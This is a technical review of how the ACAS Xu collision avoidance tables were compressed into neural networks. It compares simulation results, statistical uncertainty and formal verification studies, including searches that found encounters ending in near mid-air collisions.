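- c, if it is not the best advisory and e is positive
- 1 in all other cases

where c is a constant above 1. The factor for the best advisory is four times as large because every state has one best advisory and four others. The invented example uses c = 5, so network A's loss is 20 × 0.0225 + 5 × 0.0225 = 0.5625, more than twelve times network B's.

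With the plain squared error, the network kept the table's choice in 72 to 74 per cent of the states where the table advises a turn. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90 to 94 per cent. The network was much worse at preserving the order of the remaining advisories, because the loss does little to penalise errors in that order. The order of the best two advisories differed from the table's in 23.8 per cent of states, compared with 7.3 per cent for the strictest origami version.

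That matters because ACAS Xu uses the scores as well as the choice of advisory. It averages the scores over the states the aircraft might be in, and when there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each. If the researchers had needed only the choice, they could have trained the network just to name the best advisory.

An exact method would then have been possible too. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) store the best advisory for every table state as a branching diagram of yes-or-no questions, with identical branches merged. They use five diagrams, one per previous advisory. Each takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and gives the same advisory as its table in every state. But the diagrams contain no scores, so they cannot handle more than one intruder.

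### The simulation results

Julian and colleagues simulated each version, with sensor noise, on encounters drawn from an encounter model of the kind described earlier. *Policy error* is the share of table states in which a compressed version's best advisory differs from the table's. The origami versions are listed by tolerance.

| Version | Size (MB) | Policy error | P(NMAC) | Alert rate | P(reversal) |
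|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 2,400 | | 0.0001546 | 0.55485 | 0.007438 |
| Origami, 0.0003 | 813 | 0.34% | 0.0001545 | 0.55499 | 0.007447 |
| Origami, 0.002 | 493 | 0.36% | 0.0001545 | 0.55553 | 0.007729 |
| Origami, 0.003 | 447 | 5.98% | 0.0001296 | 0.65317 | 0.006794 |
| Origami, 0.03 | 173 | 11.61% | 0.0001554 | 0.62617 | 0.011789 |
| Neural network | 2.4 | 2.07% | 0.0001272 | 0.53128 | 0.006903 |

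The network did better than the table it approximated on all three simulated measures, with 18 per cent fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs), 4 per cent fewer encounters with an alert and 7 per cent fewer reversals.

The two strictest origami versions behaved almost exactly like the table, except that the second reversed its advisories 4 per cent more often. The version with a tolerance of 0.003 had 16 per cent fewer NMACs than the table but alerted in 18 per cent more encounters. The developers could probably have made the same trade-off with the original table by lowering the penalty for alerting. The loosest version increased alerts by a similar amount, but its P(NMAC) was slightly higher than the table's and it reversed its advisories 59 per cent more often.

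### Why policy error is a poor guide to safety

P(NMAC) did not rise with policy error, so not every departure from the table made flights more dangerous. The network differed from the table in 2.07 per cent of states and the third origami version in 5.98 per cent, yet both had fewer NMACs than the table. The loosest origami version differed in 11.61 per cent and had about as many NMACs as the table.

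Policy error is an open-loop measure that gives every grid state the same weight, even though simulated flights pass through some regions of the table constantly and others hardly ever. A mistake in a frequently visited region matters far more. The measure also counts an unnecessary turn the same as a missing one, though an unnecessary turn mainly adds an alert, while a missing one may lead to a collision. It doesn't account for mistakes that the next second's advisory corrects.

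The network also made errors more often in turn states than the average suggests. It got 6 to 10 per cent of turn states wrong but only 2.07 per cent of all states, so turns can make up no more than about a third of the table. The rest is COC, which is easier to learn. Boniol and colleagues found a much wider gap in five of the later, smaller networks, which matched 92 to 99 per cent of COC states but only 57 to 70 per cent of turn states.

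A very low policy error is still a useful sign that a compressed version will fly almost like the table, as the two origami versions below 0.4 per cent did. Above that level, policy error is a poor predictor of whether a compressed version is safer or more dangerous than the table, and only the simulations can determine that.

### How a copy could beat the original

Julian and colleagues attribute the network's advantage to its smoothness. The table uses nearest-neighbour lookup, so the region for each advisory has jagged edges. The network is a continuous function of distance, angle and speed, so its regions have smooth edges. In some places it alerts where the nearest grid point in the table would still give COC.

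One encounter illustrates this. Both versions advise a left turn, but the network does so earlier. With the table, the ownship turns too late to pass in front of the intruder. The table then switches to a right turn to pass behind it, but this also comes too late, and an NMAC follows. With the network, the ownship turns early enough to pass in front. The network also changes the turn direction near the end, which stops the ownship from turning too far and hitting the intruder.

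This is a plausible account of one flight, but it can't be the full explanation. Earlier alerts usually mean more alerts, as the researchers acknowledge, yet the network alerted in fewer encounters than the table did. The network could alert earlier in some encounters and still alert in fewer overall if its smooth boundary lies outside the table's jagged one in some places and inside it in others. Showing that smoothness caused the improvement would require a test that changes only the smoothness.

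The 2016 simulations did not test a table that used multilinear interpolation, a weighted average like the one in the 2010 study, although Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as using it. If a table with this smoother lookup had matched the network, the improvement would have come from replacing a crude lookup method, and developers with enough storage for the table would have had no reason to use a network. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a method for proving properties of neural networks, nevertheless cites the 2016 study for the claim that the network can sometimes outperform the table because it is continuous.

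### Could the difference be chance?

The study reports no margins of error, so the following is a rough calculation from its published figures. It assumes 1.5 million equally weighted encounters and independent runs for the two systems.

On those assumptions, the table had about 232 NMACs and the network about 191. The usual formula for separate samples gives the difference of 41 a standard error of √(232 + 191), or about 21. The difference is therefore about 2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in twenty. This is fair but not strong evidence that the network was safer in these encounters.

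The network's P(NMAC) is 0.82 times the table's, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.66 to 0.98, so the true reduction could be as large as a third or close to zero. The falls in alerts and reversals are much more certain, at about 41 and 5 standard errors, because those events are far more common than NMACs.

Neither assumption is quite right. The researchers describe a single set of encounters, and if both systems flew the same ones, a paired comparison would give a smaller standard error. But that comparison requires knowing how many encounters ended in an NMAC with only one system, which they do not report.

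The encounters also had unequal weights, which represented how likely each one was. This shows in the results, where P(NMAC) for the strictest origami version differs from the table's by only 0.0000001. If all 1.5 million weights were equal, one extra NMAC would raise P(NMAC) by about 0.0000007. If the set contained many dangerous encounters with small weights, there were more than 232 NMACs and the estimate is more precise than it would be with 232, but it is less precise if a few heavily weighted encounters supplied most of the total.

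### What the 18 per cent refers to

The ratio of 0.82 compares the network with the table. It is not a risk ratio, which would need P(NMAC) without any system, and the published results do not give that. The network left less risk than the table, but the share of the original risk that either removed is unknown. The results also don't separate induced from unresolved NMACs, so the network may have caused some that the table did not, even though it had 41 fewer overall.

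Julian and colleagues consider the encounters representative of those in the airspace, but they caution that the set concentrates on near misses, and more than half of its encounters led to an alert. A system that alerts slightly earlier may do well on such a set and still annoy pilots in ordinary traffic, where most aircraft pass at a comfortable distance. Julian and colleagues say that only further analysis with a broader mix of encounters can show whether the network still alerts less often in ordinary traffic.

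The 2016 simulations also did not count split advisories, in which an alert ends and then starts again. The 2018 follow-up by Julian and colleagues reports that the original table, which the network had outperformed, produced large numbers of them, and that the developers revised the table's scores for that reason.

### A hundred times slower

The network used less storage than the table but was slower. A table lookup finds a grid point and reads five scores, while the network does about 600,000 multiplications to produce them. On the researchers' machine this took 0.32 milliseconds, about 100 times as long as a lookup. A software library for fast matrix arithmetic cut the time to 77 microseconds, still about 24 times as long as a lookup. Origami compression was only about 30 per cent slower than the plain table.

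The follow-up gives 0.6 milliseconds for the large network and a factor of 50, without explaining the difference from the earlier figures. The system has a full second to choose each advisory, but it needs hundreds of evaluations in that time because it has to evaluate several possible states for each intruder, look ahead to judge how long an advisory should last, and handle up to 30 intruders at once. At 0.6 milliseconds each, 500 evaluations would take 0.3 seconds on a modern computer. On an older aircraft processor a tenth as fast, they would take 3 seconds, and the advisory would arrive too late. To cut the time, the developers replaced the single network with 45 small ones.

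## Forty-five small networks, tested on 10 million encounters in 2018

The large network of 2016 needed little memory but was too slow for an aircraft's computer. Julian and colleagues dealt with this in a 2018 follow-up, published in a journal the next year, by dividing the work among 45 small networks. They tested these on 10 million simulated encounters. The first set of networks had clearly more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table. They found two faults in how they had trained it and fixed both.

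### A revised table

The networks were also trained to copy a new table, which the developers had revised to make split advisories rarer. In a split advisory, clear of conflict (COC) interrupts an alert, and an ownship that stops turning during the interruption has less time left for its second turn. The researchers added a measure, P(split), for how often alerts are split. It was still 0.097 for the revised table.

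### Decision trees as the alternative

Julian and colleagues also considered simpler ways to shrink the table. Image compression such as JPEG 2000 would make the file smaller, but the aircraft's computer would have to unpack the whole table into memory before using it. Support vector machines, which describe a function using a subset of its training examples, need computing time that grows at least with the square of the number of examples, and the table has 120 million.

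Decision trees were the best alternative. The program splits the states at the threshold that best separates high scores from low ones, then splits each resulting group the same way until the tree reaches a set depth. The tree stores the average scores for each group of states at the bottom.

Trees of up to 100 megabytes had about three times the large network's policy error. Some larger trees had a lower policy error than the network, but they were close to or beyond the researchers' limit of 120 megabytes.

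The comparison slightly favours the network, because its asymmetric loss protected the best advisory and the method for building trees did not. The researchers also didn't test the trees in simulated encounters, so the effect of the trees' errors on safety is unknown.

### Why pruning failed

The large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Every connection between two units requires a multiplication, so the researchers first tried *pruning*, which removes connections that have little effect on the output. Other researchers had removed 90 per cent of the connections in image-recognition networks without losing accuracy.

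Julian and colleagues removed the 2 per cent of connections with weights closest to zero, retrained the network so that the remaining ones could compensate, and repeated this. With 40 per cent of the connections gone, the advisories had changed only slightly. At 60 per cent, the error in the scores and the policy error had both doubled, and at 80 per cent the advisories were drastically different. The changes were scattered across the state space, because a weight in an early layer affects every score.

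Removing 60 per cent of the multiplications makes a network at most 2.5 times as fast, and keeping track of which connections remain reduces that gain. Even removing 90 per cent would have made it at most 10 times as fast, far short of 50. The network unsurprisingly had few connections to spare, since it had to reproduce 600 million numbers with 600,000 weights.

### One network for each part of the table

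The second attempt instead split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The researchers trained a separate network on each part.

Each small network takes the other five state variables as inputs and has six hidden layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 weights and constants. All 45 networks need about as much memory as the large network, but the system evaluates only one per state. The runtime fell to 0.97 times the table's. Each network took about two hours to train, so four graphics processors could train all 45 in a day, compared with four days for the large network.

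Splitting the table means that the small networks learn separately, whereas a single network can use what it learns at one value of τ to improve its scores at the next. The scores can also jump when the system changes from one network to another, so the array is no longer continuous in τ.

Boniol and colleagues doubt that τ was the best variable to split on. When their software searched for the variable order that would make their decision diagrams most compact, it put τ last, which suggests that τ affects the advisory less than the other variables. Julian and colleagues describe no other way of splitting the table, so it isn't clear how much a better split would have helped.

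Boniol and colleagues also timed small networks of this kind on modern hardware. On a desktop computer, a network took 1.6 microseconds on average, and a lookup in their table took 123. On four small embedded boards, which could not hold the tables, the networks averaged between 72 and 514 microseconds. At 514 microseconds each, the 500 evaluations assumed earlier would take about 0.26 seconds, well within the one-second cycle. The timings are only a rough guide, because the shortest desktop time for a network, 9 nanoseconds, is too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications it requires.

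### Three versions of the array

Julian and colleagues simulated the revised table and three successive versions of the array, with sensor noise and varied encounter geometries:

| Version | P(NMAC) | Alert rate | P(reversal) | P(split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 0.0001472 | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First array | 0.0001846 | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| COC penalty moved outside the networks | 0.0001564 | 0.6098 | 0.0435 | 0.0754 |
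| Also trained with online costs | 0.0001451 | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The first array had 25 per cent more NMACs and 76 per cent more reversals than the table. It alerted in 15 per cent fewer encounters, but some of the missing alerts were probably necessary.

### A jump that the networks could not copy

The first fault involved a penalty in the table. The table lowers the score of COC when the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight. This stops the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course for a collision.

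The penalty starts abruptly when the aircraft are on course to pass less than 4,000 feet apart. In a hypothetical example, the ownship flies at 400 feet per second, and an intruder 12,000 feet ahead crosses from right to left at 300 feet per second. If the intruder is now 4,010 feet to the right of the ownship's path, the aircraft will pass just under 4,000 feet apart and the penalty applies. Moving the intruder 20 feet to the left, to 3,990 feet, increases the passing distance to just over 4,000 feet and removes the penalty. When the intruder is far away, the COC score is about 0 without the penalty and −15 or lower with it.

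Most other penalties don't cause such jumps, because dynamic programming spreads them to neighbouring states and the scores change gradually. The COC penalty doesn't spread, since once the system has chosen COC, the previous advisory is COC and the penalty no longer applies a second later.

A neural network is a continuous function, so it can only approximate a jump with a very steep slope. That slope requires many units and large weights, which makes the network's other scores less accurate. The first array blurred the edges of the penalty region and had errors at close range, where a wrong advisory leaves the least time for correction.

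The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had the software add it back to the networks' scores in flight. They could do this because the penalty depends only on a short calculation. With the ownship at the origin and flying along the x axis, the intruder is at x = ρ cos θ and y = ρ sin θ, and its velocity relative to the ownship is

dx = v_int cos ψ − v_own and dy = v_int sin ψ

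The time until the aircraft are closest, and their distance at that moment, are

t = −(x × dx + y × dy) ÷ (dx² + dy²)

d = √((x + t × dx)² + (y + t × dy)²)

The y coordinate is positive to the left, so the intruder in the example, 6,000 feet to the right, has y = −6,000. With dx = −400 and dy = 300, t is 6,600,000 ÷ 250,000 = 26.4 seconds. The intruder will then be at x = 1,440 and y = 1,920, which is 2,400 feet away, so the penalty applies.

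The networks now learned smoother scores and became more accurate throughout, including at close range. P(NMAC) fell by 15 per cent, but reversals fell by only 8 per cent and were still far more common than with the table.

### Training for the scores that the aircraft uses

The remaining reversals were puzzling because the networks' advisories now matched the table's well in open-loop plots. The researchers then found that the simulated system applied online costs to the raw scores before using them. Designers use these costs to tune the system, and one of them keeps a strong turn from ending too early. The costs enlarged the region of strong turns around the ownship when the system used the table, but had much less effect when it used the networks.

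The asymmetric loss caused this, because training with it widens the gap between the scores of the best and second-best advisories. The same problem occurred in the earlier example of online costs, where the table scored COC at −1.0 and strong left at −1.2. The compressed version scored them at −0.8 and −1.6, so an online cost of 0.5 on COC was no longer enough to continue the turn.

To fix this, the researchers applied the online costs to the table's scores to find the best advisory, then used that advisory in the training loss. The networks still learned the raw scores. In the example, strong left is now the best advisory, so the errors tend to raise its score and lower that of COC. If a network gives both a score of −1.1, the online cost lowers COC to −1.6, and the turn continues as it would with the table.

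This reduced reversals by 28 per cent, much more than the first repair had, and reduced P(NMAC) by another 7 per cent. But the networks now depend on one set of online costs, so the designers may have to retrain them if those costs change substantially.

### What the two faults do not explain

The alert rate rose with each repair, from 57 to 61 to 65 per cent, and the two faults don't obviously explain why. The rate is the share of encounters with at least one alert. The first alert in an encounter always follows COC, so it comes from one of the nine networks for which the previous advisory is COC. Neither the COC penalty nor the online cost that follows a strong turn ever applied to those networks' part of the table.

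Other online costs may have contributed. Another possible cause is the system's look-ahead, which estimates how long an advisory should last and so may evaluate states in which a turn has already begun. Julian and colleagues don't discuss the question.

If P(split) is a share of all encounters, like the other measures, split advisories occurred in 14.5 per cent of the encounters with an alert when the system used the table, and in about 12.3 per cent with each of the three arrays. The arrays were therefore better than the table in this respect, and P(split) rose from one version to the next only because they alerted in more encounters.

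### Was the final array safer than the table?

The final array had a slightly lower P(NMAC) than the table. Julian and colleagues give no margins of error, so the figures below were calculated separately, using their results. The calculation assumes equally weighted encounters and independent runs, as with the 2016 study.

| Version | NMACs in 10 million encounters | Difference from the table | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors |
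|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1,472 | | | |
| First array | 1,846 | +374 | 58 | 6.5 |
| COC penalty moved outside | 1,564 | +92 | 55 | 1.7 |
| Also trained with online costs | 1,451 | −21 | 54 | −0.4 |

Chance can't explain the first array's result. But the final array is statistically indistinguishable from the table, because two equally safe systems would differ by at least 21 NMACs in about 70 per cent of such tests. The final array's true P(NMAC) could plausibly be anywhere from 9 per cent below the table's to 6 per cent above it.

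A paired comparison would be more sensitive if both systems flew the same encounters. Even then, a difference of 21 would reach two standard errors only if the systems had different outcomes in at most about 110 encounters. That seems unlikely, since the number of encounters with an alert differed by 192,000.

The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. Networks start from random weights, so a second array trained the same way might have had a somewhat higher or lower P(NMAC). The researchers report only one result for each version.

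The differences in the other measures are far too large to be due to chance. The final array alerted in 3 per cent fewer encounters than the table and had 17 per cent fewer split advisories, but 16 per cent more reversals.

Julian and colleagues write in their abstract that the network "improves the safety and efficiency" of the system, but their simulations do not support the claim about safety. The evidence on efficiency is mixed, with fewer alerts and splits but more reversals. They conclude more cautiously that the networks perform as well as the table and can replace it. This fairly describes the NMAC results but overstates the networks' performance on reversals, which the developers of ACAS X had worked hard to reduce.

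### Two encounters and a ten-aircraft test

Julian and colleagues illustrate the networks' advantage with two encounters that ended in an NMAC with the table but safely with the networks. In the first, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier, which gave the ownship enough time to turn away. In the second, the networks advised a turn in the opposite direction from the table's. The researchers attribute such successes to the networks' smoother interpolation between grid points, the same explanation they gave in 2016.

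These encounters show that the networks can do better than the table, but not that this is typical. If both systems flew the same equally weighted encounters, the totals of 1,472 and 1,451 imply that the networks prevented only 21 more NMACs than the table did. For example, if there were 100 NMACs that only the networks prevented, there were 79 that only the table prevented. The paper gives no example of an NMAC that only the table prevented. One would help show whether the networks' smoothness, which prevents NMACs in some encounters, causes them in others.

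The researchers also simulated ten aircraft that all used the networks. Each started at a random position and velocity and flew straight unless the system told it to turn. When there are several intruders, the system can either add up the scores it calculates for each one or consider only the worst case. During the 80-second simulation, no two aircraft came closer than 5,564 feet, although a few received reversals. This shows that the method can work, but a single run without a comparison to the table gives no estimate of the risk in crowded airspace.

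### Why the 2016 figures are not comparable

The revised table's P(NMAC) is 5 per cent lower than the original table's was in the 2016 simulations, but its P(reversal) is 3.6 times as high. The encounters had also changed, so the revision may not have caused these differences. Julian and colleagues don't report running the original table on the new encounters, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

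The large network had a lower P(NMAC) in 2016 than the final array of 45 small networks had in 2018, but this doesn't mean that one large network is safer. Comparing the networks with the table in the same study is more informative. The ratio of the networks' P(NMAC) to the table's was 0.82 in 2016 and 0.99 in 2018, with a 95 per cent range of 0.91 to 1.06 for the 2018 figure. The larger 2018 test shows no sign of the earlier advantage, but it doesn't disprove that advantage, because both the networks and the table were different.

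The researchers also report no simulation of a large network trained on the revised table. The first array may have done badly because its networks were small, or because the revised table was harder to copy. The COC penalty may have made the table harder to copy, if it was one of the changes made to prevent split advisories.

### Later comparisons

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later research on compressing ACAS X tables. Most of the comparisons it describes are proofs or checks of individual table states, not simulations of random encounters, so the 2018 study still seems to be the fullest direct test of networks against a table in simulated traffic.

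Boniol and colleagues found that five publicly available networks matched their tables in only 57 to 70 per cent of turn states. But those five tables have nearly 90 million states each, about 450 million in total, while the table in the original compression study has 120 million. The public networks also have 50 units per layer instead of 45, so they are not the ones Julian and colleagues describe. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing the networks with a different version of the table.

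In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues compared networks with a table in closed loop, but without random encounters. They trained 50 small networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft. The networks chose the table's advisory in 94.4 per cent of states. They then calculated every position that the aircraft could reach if the intruder flew straight and the ownship turned exactly as advised. When the aircraft lost vertical separation, they were guaranteed to be at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally with the networks and 781 feet with the table. If either aircraft could deviate by 0.1 degrees per second, these minimums fell to 819 and 410 feet.

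These results agree with the 2018 finding that networks can replace a table without adding risk, but they cover only one pair of speeds. The method also overestimates the range of positions the aircraft can reach, so a smaller guaranteed distance for the table doesn't prove that aircraft using it would come closer together.

Julian and colleagues acknowledged that millions of simulated encounters can't guarantee that the networks behave correctly in every possible state, and suggested using formal proofs as well. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports a later search that found encounters in which the networks cause a collision.

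## Proofs and exhaustive searches of the networks, 2017 to 2024

Starting in 2017, researchers tried to check whole regions of states at once, which simulations of single encounters cannot do. Some tried to prove that the networks never make a particular mistake, while others searched systematically for flights that end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

### What Reluplex proved

Each of the 45 public ACAS Xu networks has 300 hidden units, and each unit outputs zero when its total is negative. If we knew which units output zero, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, and a standard method could check whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden advisory. But there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of zeros. *Reluplex* avoids trying them all by letting a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its total, then adjusting other values to correct it. It splits the problem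 into two cases only if the same unit keeps needing correction.

In this way its developers proved that 42 of the networks never output clear of conflict (COC) in certain situations with the intruder directly ahead. They also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. They failed to prove that another network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, because the program ran out of time.

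When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network should either advise continuing the turn or output COC. Reluplex also found an input for which the network did neither and its output disagreed with the table. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

Rounding in the program's ordinary computer arithmetic leaves a small gap in the proofs. A larger limitation is that the proofs are open-loop, meaning they cover the network's advice at a single moment and not how the encounter then unfolds. A network that always advises a turn when the intruder is directly ahead may still advise the wrong direction, or reverse the turn a few seconds later. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* calls such properties sanity checks.

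### Formal checks of the ACAS Xa table

The tables needed checking too. As part of the development of ACAS Xa, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared the thirteenth version of its table with a set of advisories they had proved safe (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

They began by working out a *safe region* for each advisory, meaning all the positions and speeds from which following that advisory cannot lead to an NMAC. Suppose the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The ownship's height gain after t seconds is at least

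h(t) = v × t + (a ÷ 2) × t²

until it reaches the advised rate, where v is its present vertical rate and a is a quarter of a g, or about 8 feet per second squared. After that it gains at least 25 feet every second. An ownship in level flight whose pilot responds at once reaches the advised rate after 3.1 seconds, 39 feet higher, and is 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. A level intruder at the ownship's original altitude is therefore in the safe region if it needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. The full model also allows for a pilot who takes up to 5 seconds to respond and may drift the wrong way in the meantime.

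The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that no NMAC can occur if the system always chooses an advisory whose safe region contains the intruder. They then compared these regions with the table's advisory at each grid point. Parts of the table passed, but in other parts the advisory could lead to an NMAC. The researchers reported those parts to the developers.

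Some of the failures were false alarms, because the comparison rejected any advisory that would not be safe to follow forever, although ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory a few seconds later. In a follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues also accepted advisories that a later one could correct. Some of the system's advisories still conflicted with their theorem.

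That is less surprising than it sounds, because a table optimised to limit both alerts and collisions will accept a small enough risk of collision to avoid alerting. The proofs also assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They cover only climbs and descents, so they can't show whether the ACAS Xu table gives dangerous turn advisories.

### The same test on networks

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the more lenient test to neural networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They used VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system loosely based on an early ACAS Xa, because the real system was not public. Reluplex can handle only straight boundaries, so they replaced the curved edges of the safe regions with short line segments and cut the regions into thin slices.

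They then used Reluplex to check, slice by slice, whether a network ever gives an advisory that no later one can correct when a better choice exists. This happened in 3,957 of 42,032 slices, or 9.4 per cent. About two thirds of the failures were COC advisories, some given when a collision was only seconds away, so the networks needed improvement.

Many other failures are due more to the test than to the networks. In places, the only safe choice changes from climbing to descending at a single point. To pass, a network would have to switch at exactly that point, which an approximation will practically never do. Julian and colleagues propose testing only the states in which at least two advisories are safe.

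A later study, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), had more success with vertical networks. It proved that the networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe for level flight, taking about 20 minutes for each. But it also found an encounter in which another network unsafely reverses a climb into a descent.

### Following every possible flight

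Safe regions let analysts judge one advisory at a time. Another method follows the aircraft, as a simulation does, but from all starting positions at once. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer used this method on VerticalCAS and on HorizontalCAS, a similar stand-in for ACAS Xu.

HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, each with five layers of 25 units. Its ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and its intruder at 185. The researchers divided the possible relative positions and headings into 74.1 million cells and proceeded as follows:

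1. For each cell, a verification program found every advisory that the networks could give anywhere inside it.
2. The researchers assumed that any of these advisories could come up at any point in the cell, and calculated everywhere the aircraft could be one second later.
3. They marked all the cells that this region touched and repeated the calculation from there.
4. They stopped when the marked cells included an NMAC, or when the set of marked cells no longer changed.

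The first step took 227 hours of processor time. The set stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation, and no marked cell was closer than 1,046 feet. The calculation covers only whole seconds, but two aircraft at these speeds can't get more than 385 feet closer in a second, so they also stay well over 500 feet apart in between. This proves the separation for unlimited time, which no number of simulations could do.

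The result holds only if the intruder flies perfectly straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. With slightly looser limits, the marked cells reached a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerting, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. The new networks were safe even if both aircraft deviated by 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often.

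The proof also failed when both aircraft had the same speed, and when position measurements could be off by 5 per cent. These failures do not show that the networks are unsafe, because steps 2 and 3 add flights that could never happen, and the NMAC may have occurred in one of those.

For VerticalCAS, the researchers proved safety against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration was up to 5 feet per second squared above or below the expected value. When the pilot responded 3 seconds late, the method found many possible NMACs. The network would issue an advisory to descend while the pilot was still following an older one to climb, and by the time the pilot responded, the network had reversed the advisory. The proof succeeded again once the researchers added an online cost that blocks a second reversal, much as the developers of ACAS Xa had done.

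### The full set of 45 networks

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to the 45-network version of ACAS Xu. They covered every instant rather than one per second, but only for an ownship flying at 700 feet per second and an intruder at 600. Both aircraft flew at the same altitude, and the intruder appeared 8,000 feet away and flew straight.

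Clavière and colleagues divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small sets. After 12 days of computation, they had proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the sets by volume. The share was lowest, about 75 per cent, when the intruder came from ahead on the left or right. They suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust system whenever it enters a state that has not been proved safe.

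Some of the missing 9.7 per cent can't be due to the networks. If the intruder is exactly head-on, the aircraft close at 1,300 feet per second. The ownship in this model flies straight for the first second, and even if it then makes the strongest turn available, the two come within about 485 feet of each other, so no choice of advisories could prevent that NMAC. The networks normally begin to act at 60,760 feet, or 10 nautical miles, which leaves much more time.

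### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran set out to prove the same 45 networks safe from the full 10 nautical miles and at every speed the networks were trained for, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder.

Their assumptions all favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and flies straight when the output is COC. A real system would have to handle much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

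Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With rounded inputs, the network can receive only a finite number of them, so a computer can run it on each one instead of analysing the inside of the network. The simulated aircraft still move without rounding.

There are too many possible flights to follow them all forward from 10 nautical miles. Most never come near a collision, so the researchers started from the collisions and worked backwards:

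1. They divided all possible NMACs into 1,267,200 small sets by position, heading, speeds, last advisory and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout.
2. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for the last advisory to bring them there.
3. They ran the rounded networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the networks really give that advisory.
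4. They repeated this, second by second. If no states remained, the NMACs in that set could never happen. If the search reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, it had found a complete flight that ends in an NMAC.

A flight found in this way might result only from the rounding, so the researchers replayed it with the original networks. If the replay ended safely, they halved the rounding steps and searched again. They prove that this process must end, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with an NMAC in the original system.

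The search usually found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The original networks failed in the same encounters.

### Four collisions, two of them induced

Bak and Tran publish the starting positions for four of these encounters. The last column below shows what would have happened without the system, calculated from those positions with the 2018 study's formula for closest approach. These results are not in Bak and Tran's paper.

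| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Distance in the NMAC (ft) | Distance if the ownship had flown straight (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 | 1,113 | 309 | 493 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 254 | 4,260 |
| Fast ownship, different altitudes at first | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 | 56,000 when vertical separation ends |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | under 500 | 75 |

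In the tail chase, the intruder approaches from behind on the left and is set to cross well behind the ownship, then overtake it on the right. The ownship would be safe if it stayed on course, but the networks output right-turn advisories for almost a minute, until the ownship is in the intruder's path. Bak and Tran use this induced collision to warn against judging a system by its average risk alone.

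The NMAC in the encounter with the fast ownship was also induced. If the aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed each other after 39 seconds and lost vertical separation 36 seconds later, when they were about 9 nautical miles apart. The networks' long right turn kept the ownship close to the intruder until their altitudes matched. The aircraft came only 1.5 feet inside the NMAC limit.

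The other two encounters would have ended in an NMAC anyway. In the first, the networks selected a turn that brought the aircraft closer together. Bak and Tran suggest that the ownship was too slow and that the networks should start turning it at a longer range. But the ownship had about 50 seconds to add 7 feet to its distance from the intruder, so slowness can't be the main problem.

Their explanation for the slow intruder is more convincing. A few seconds before that NMAC, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The direction is practically the same, but the network receives a very different number, and its advisory changes from weak left to strong right.

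### A proof for very fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a fast ownship. For ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, with steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found the fast-ownship NMAC described above.

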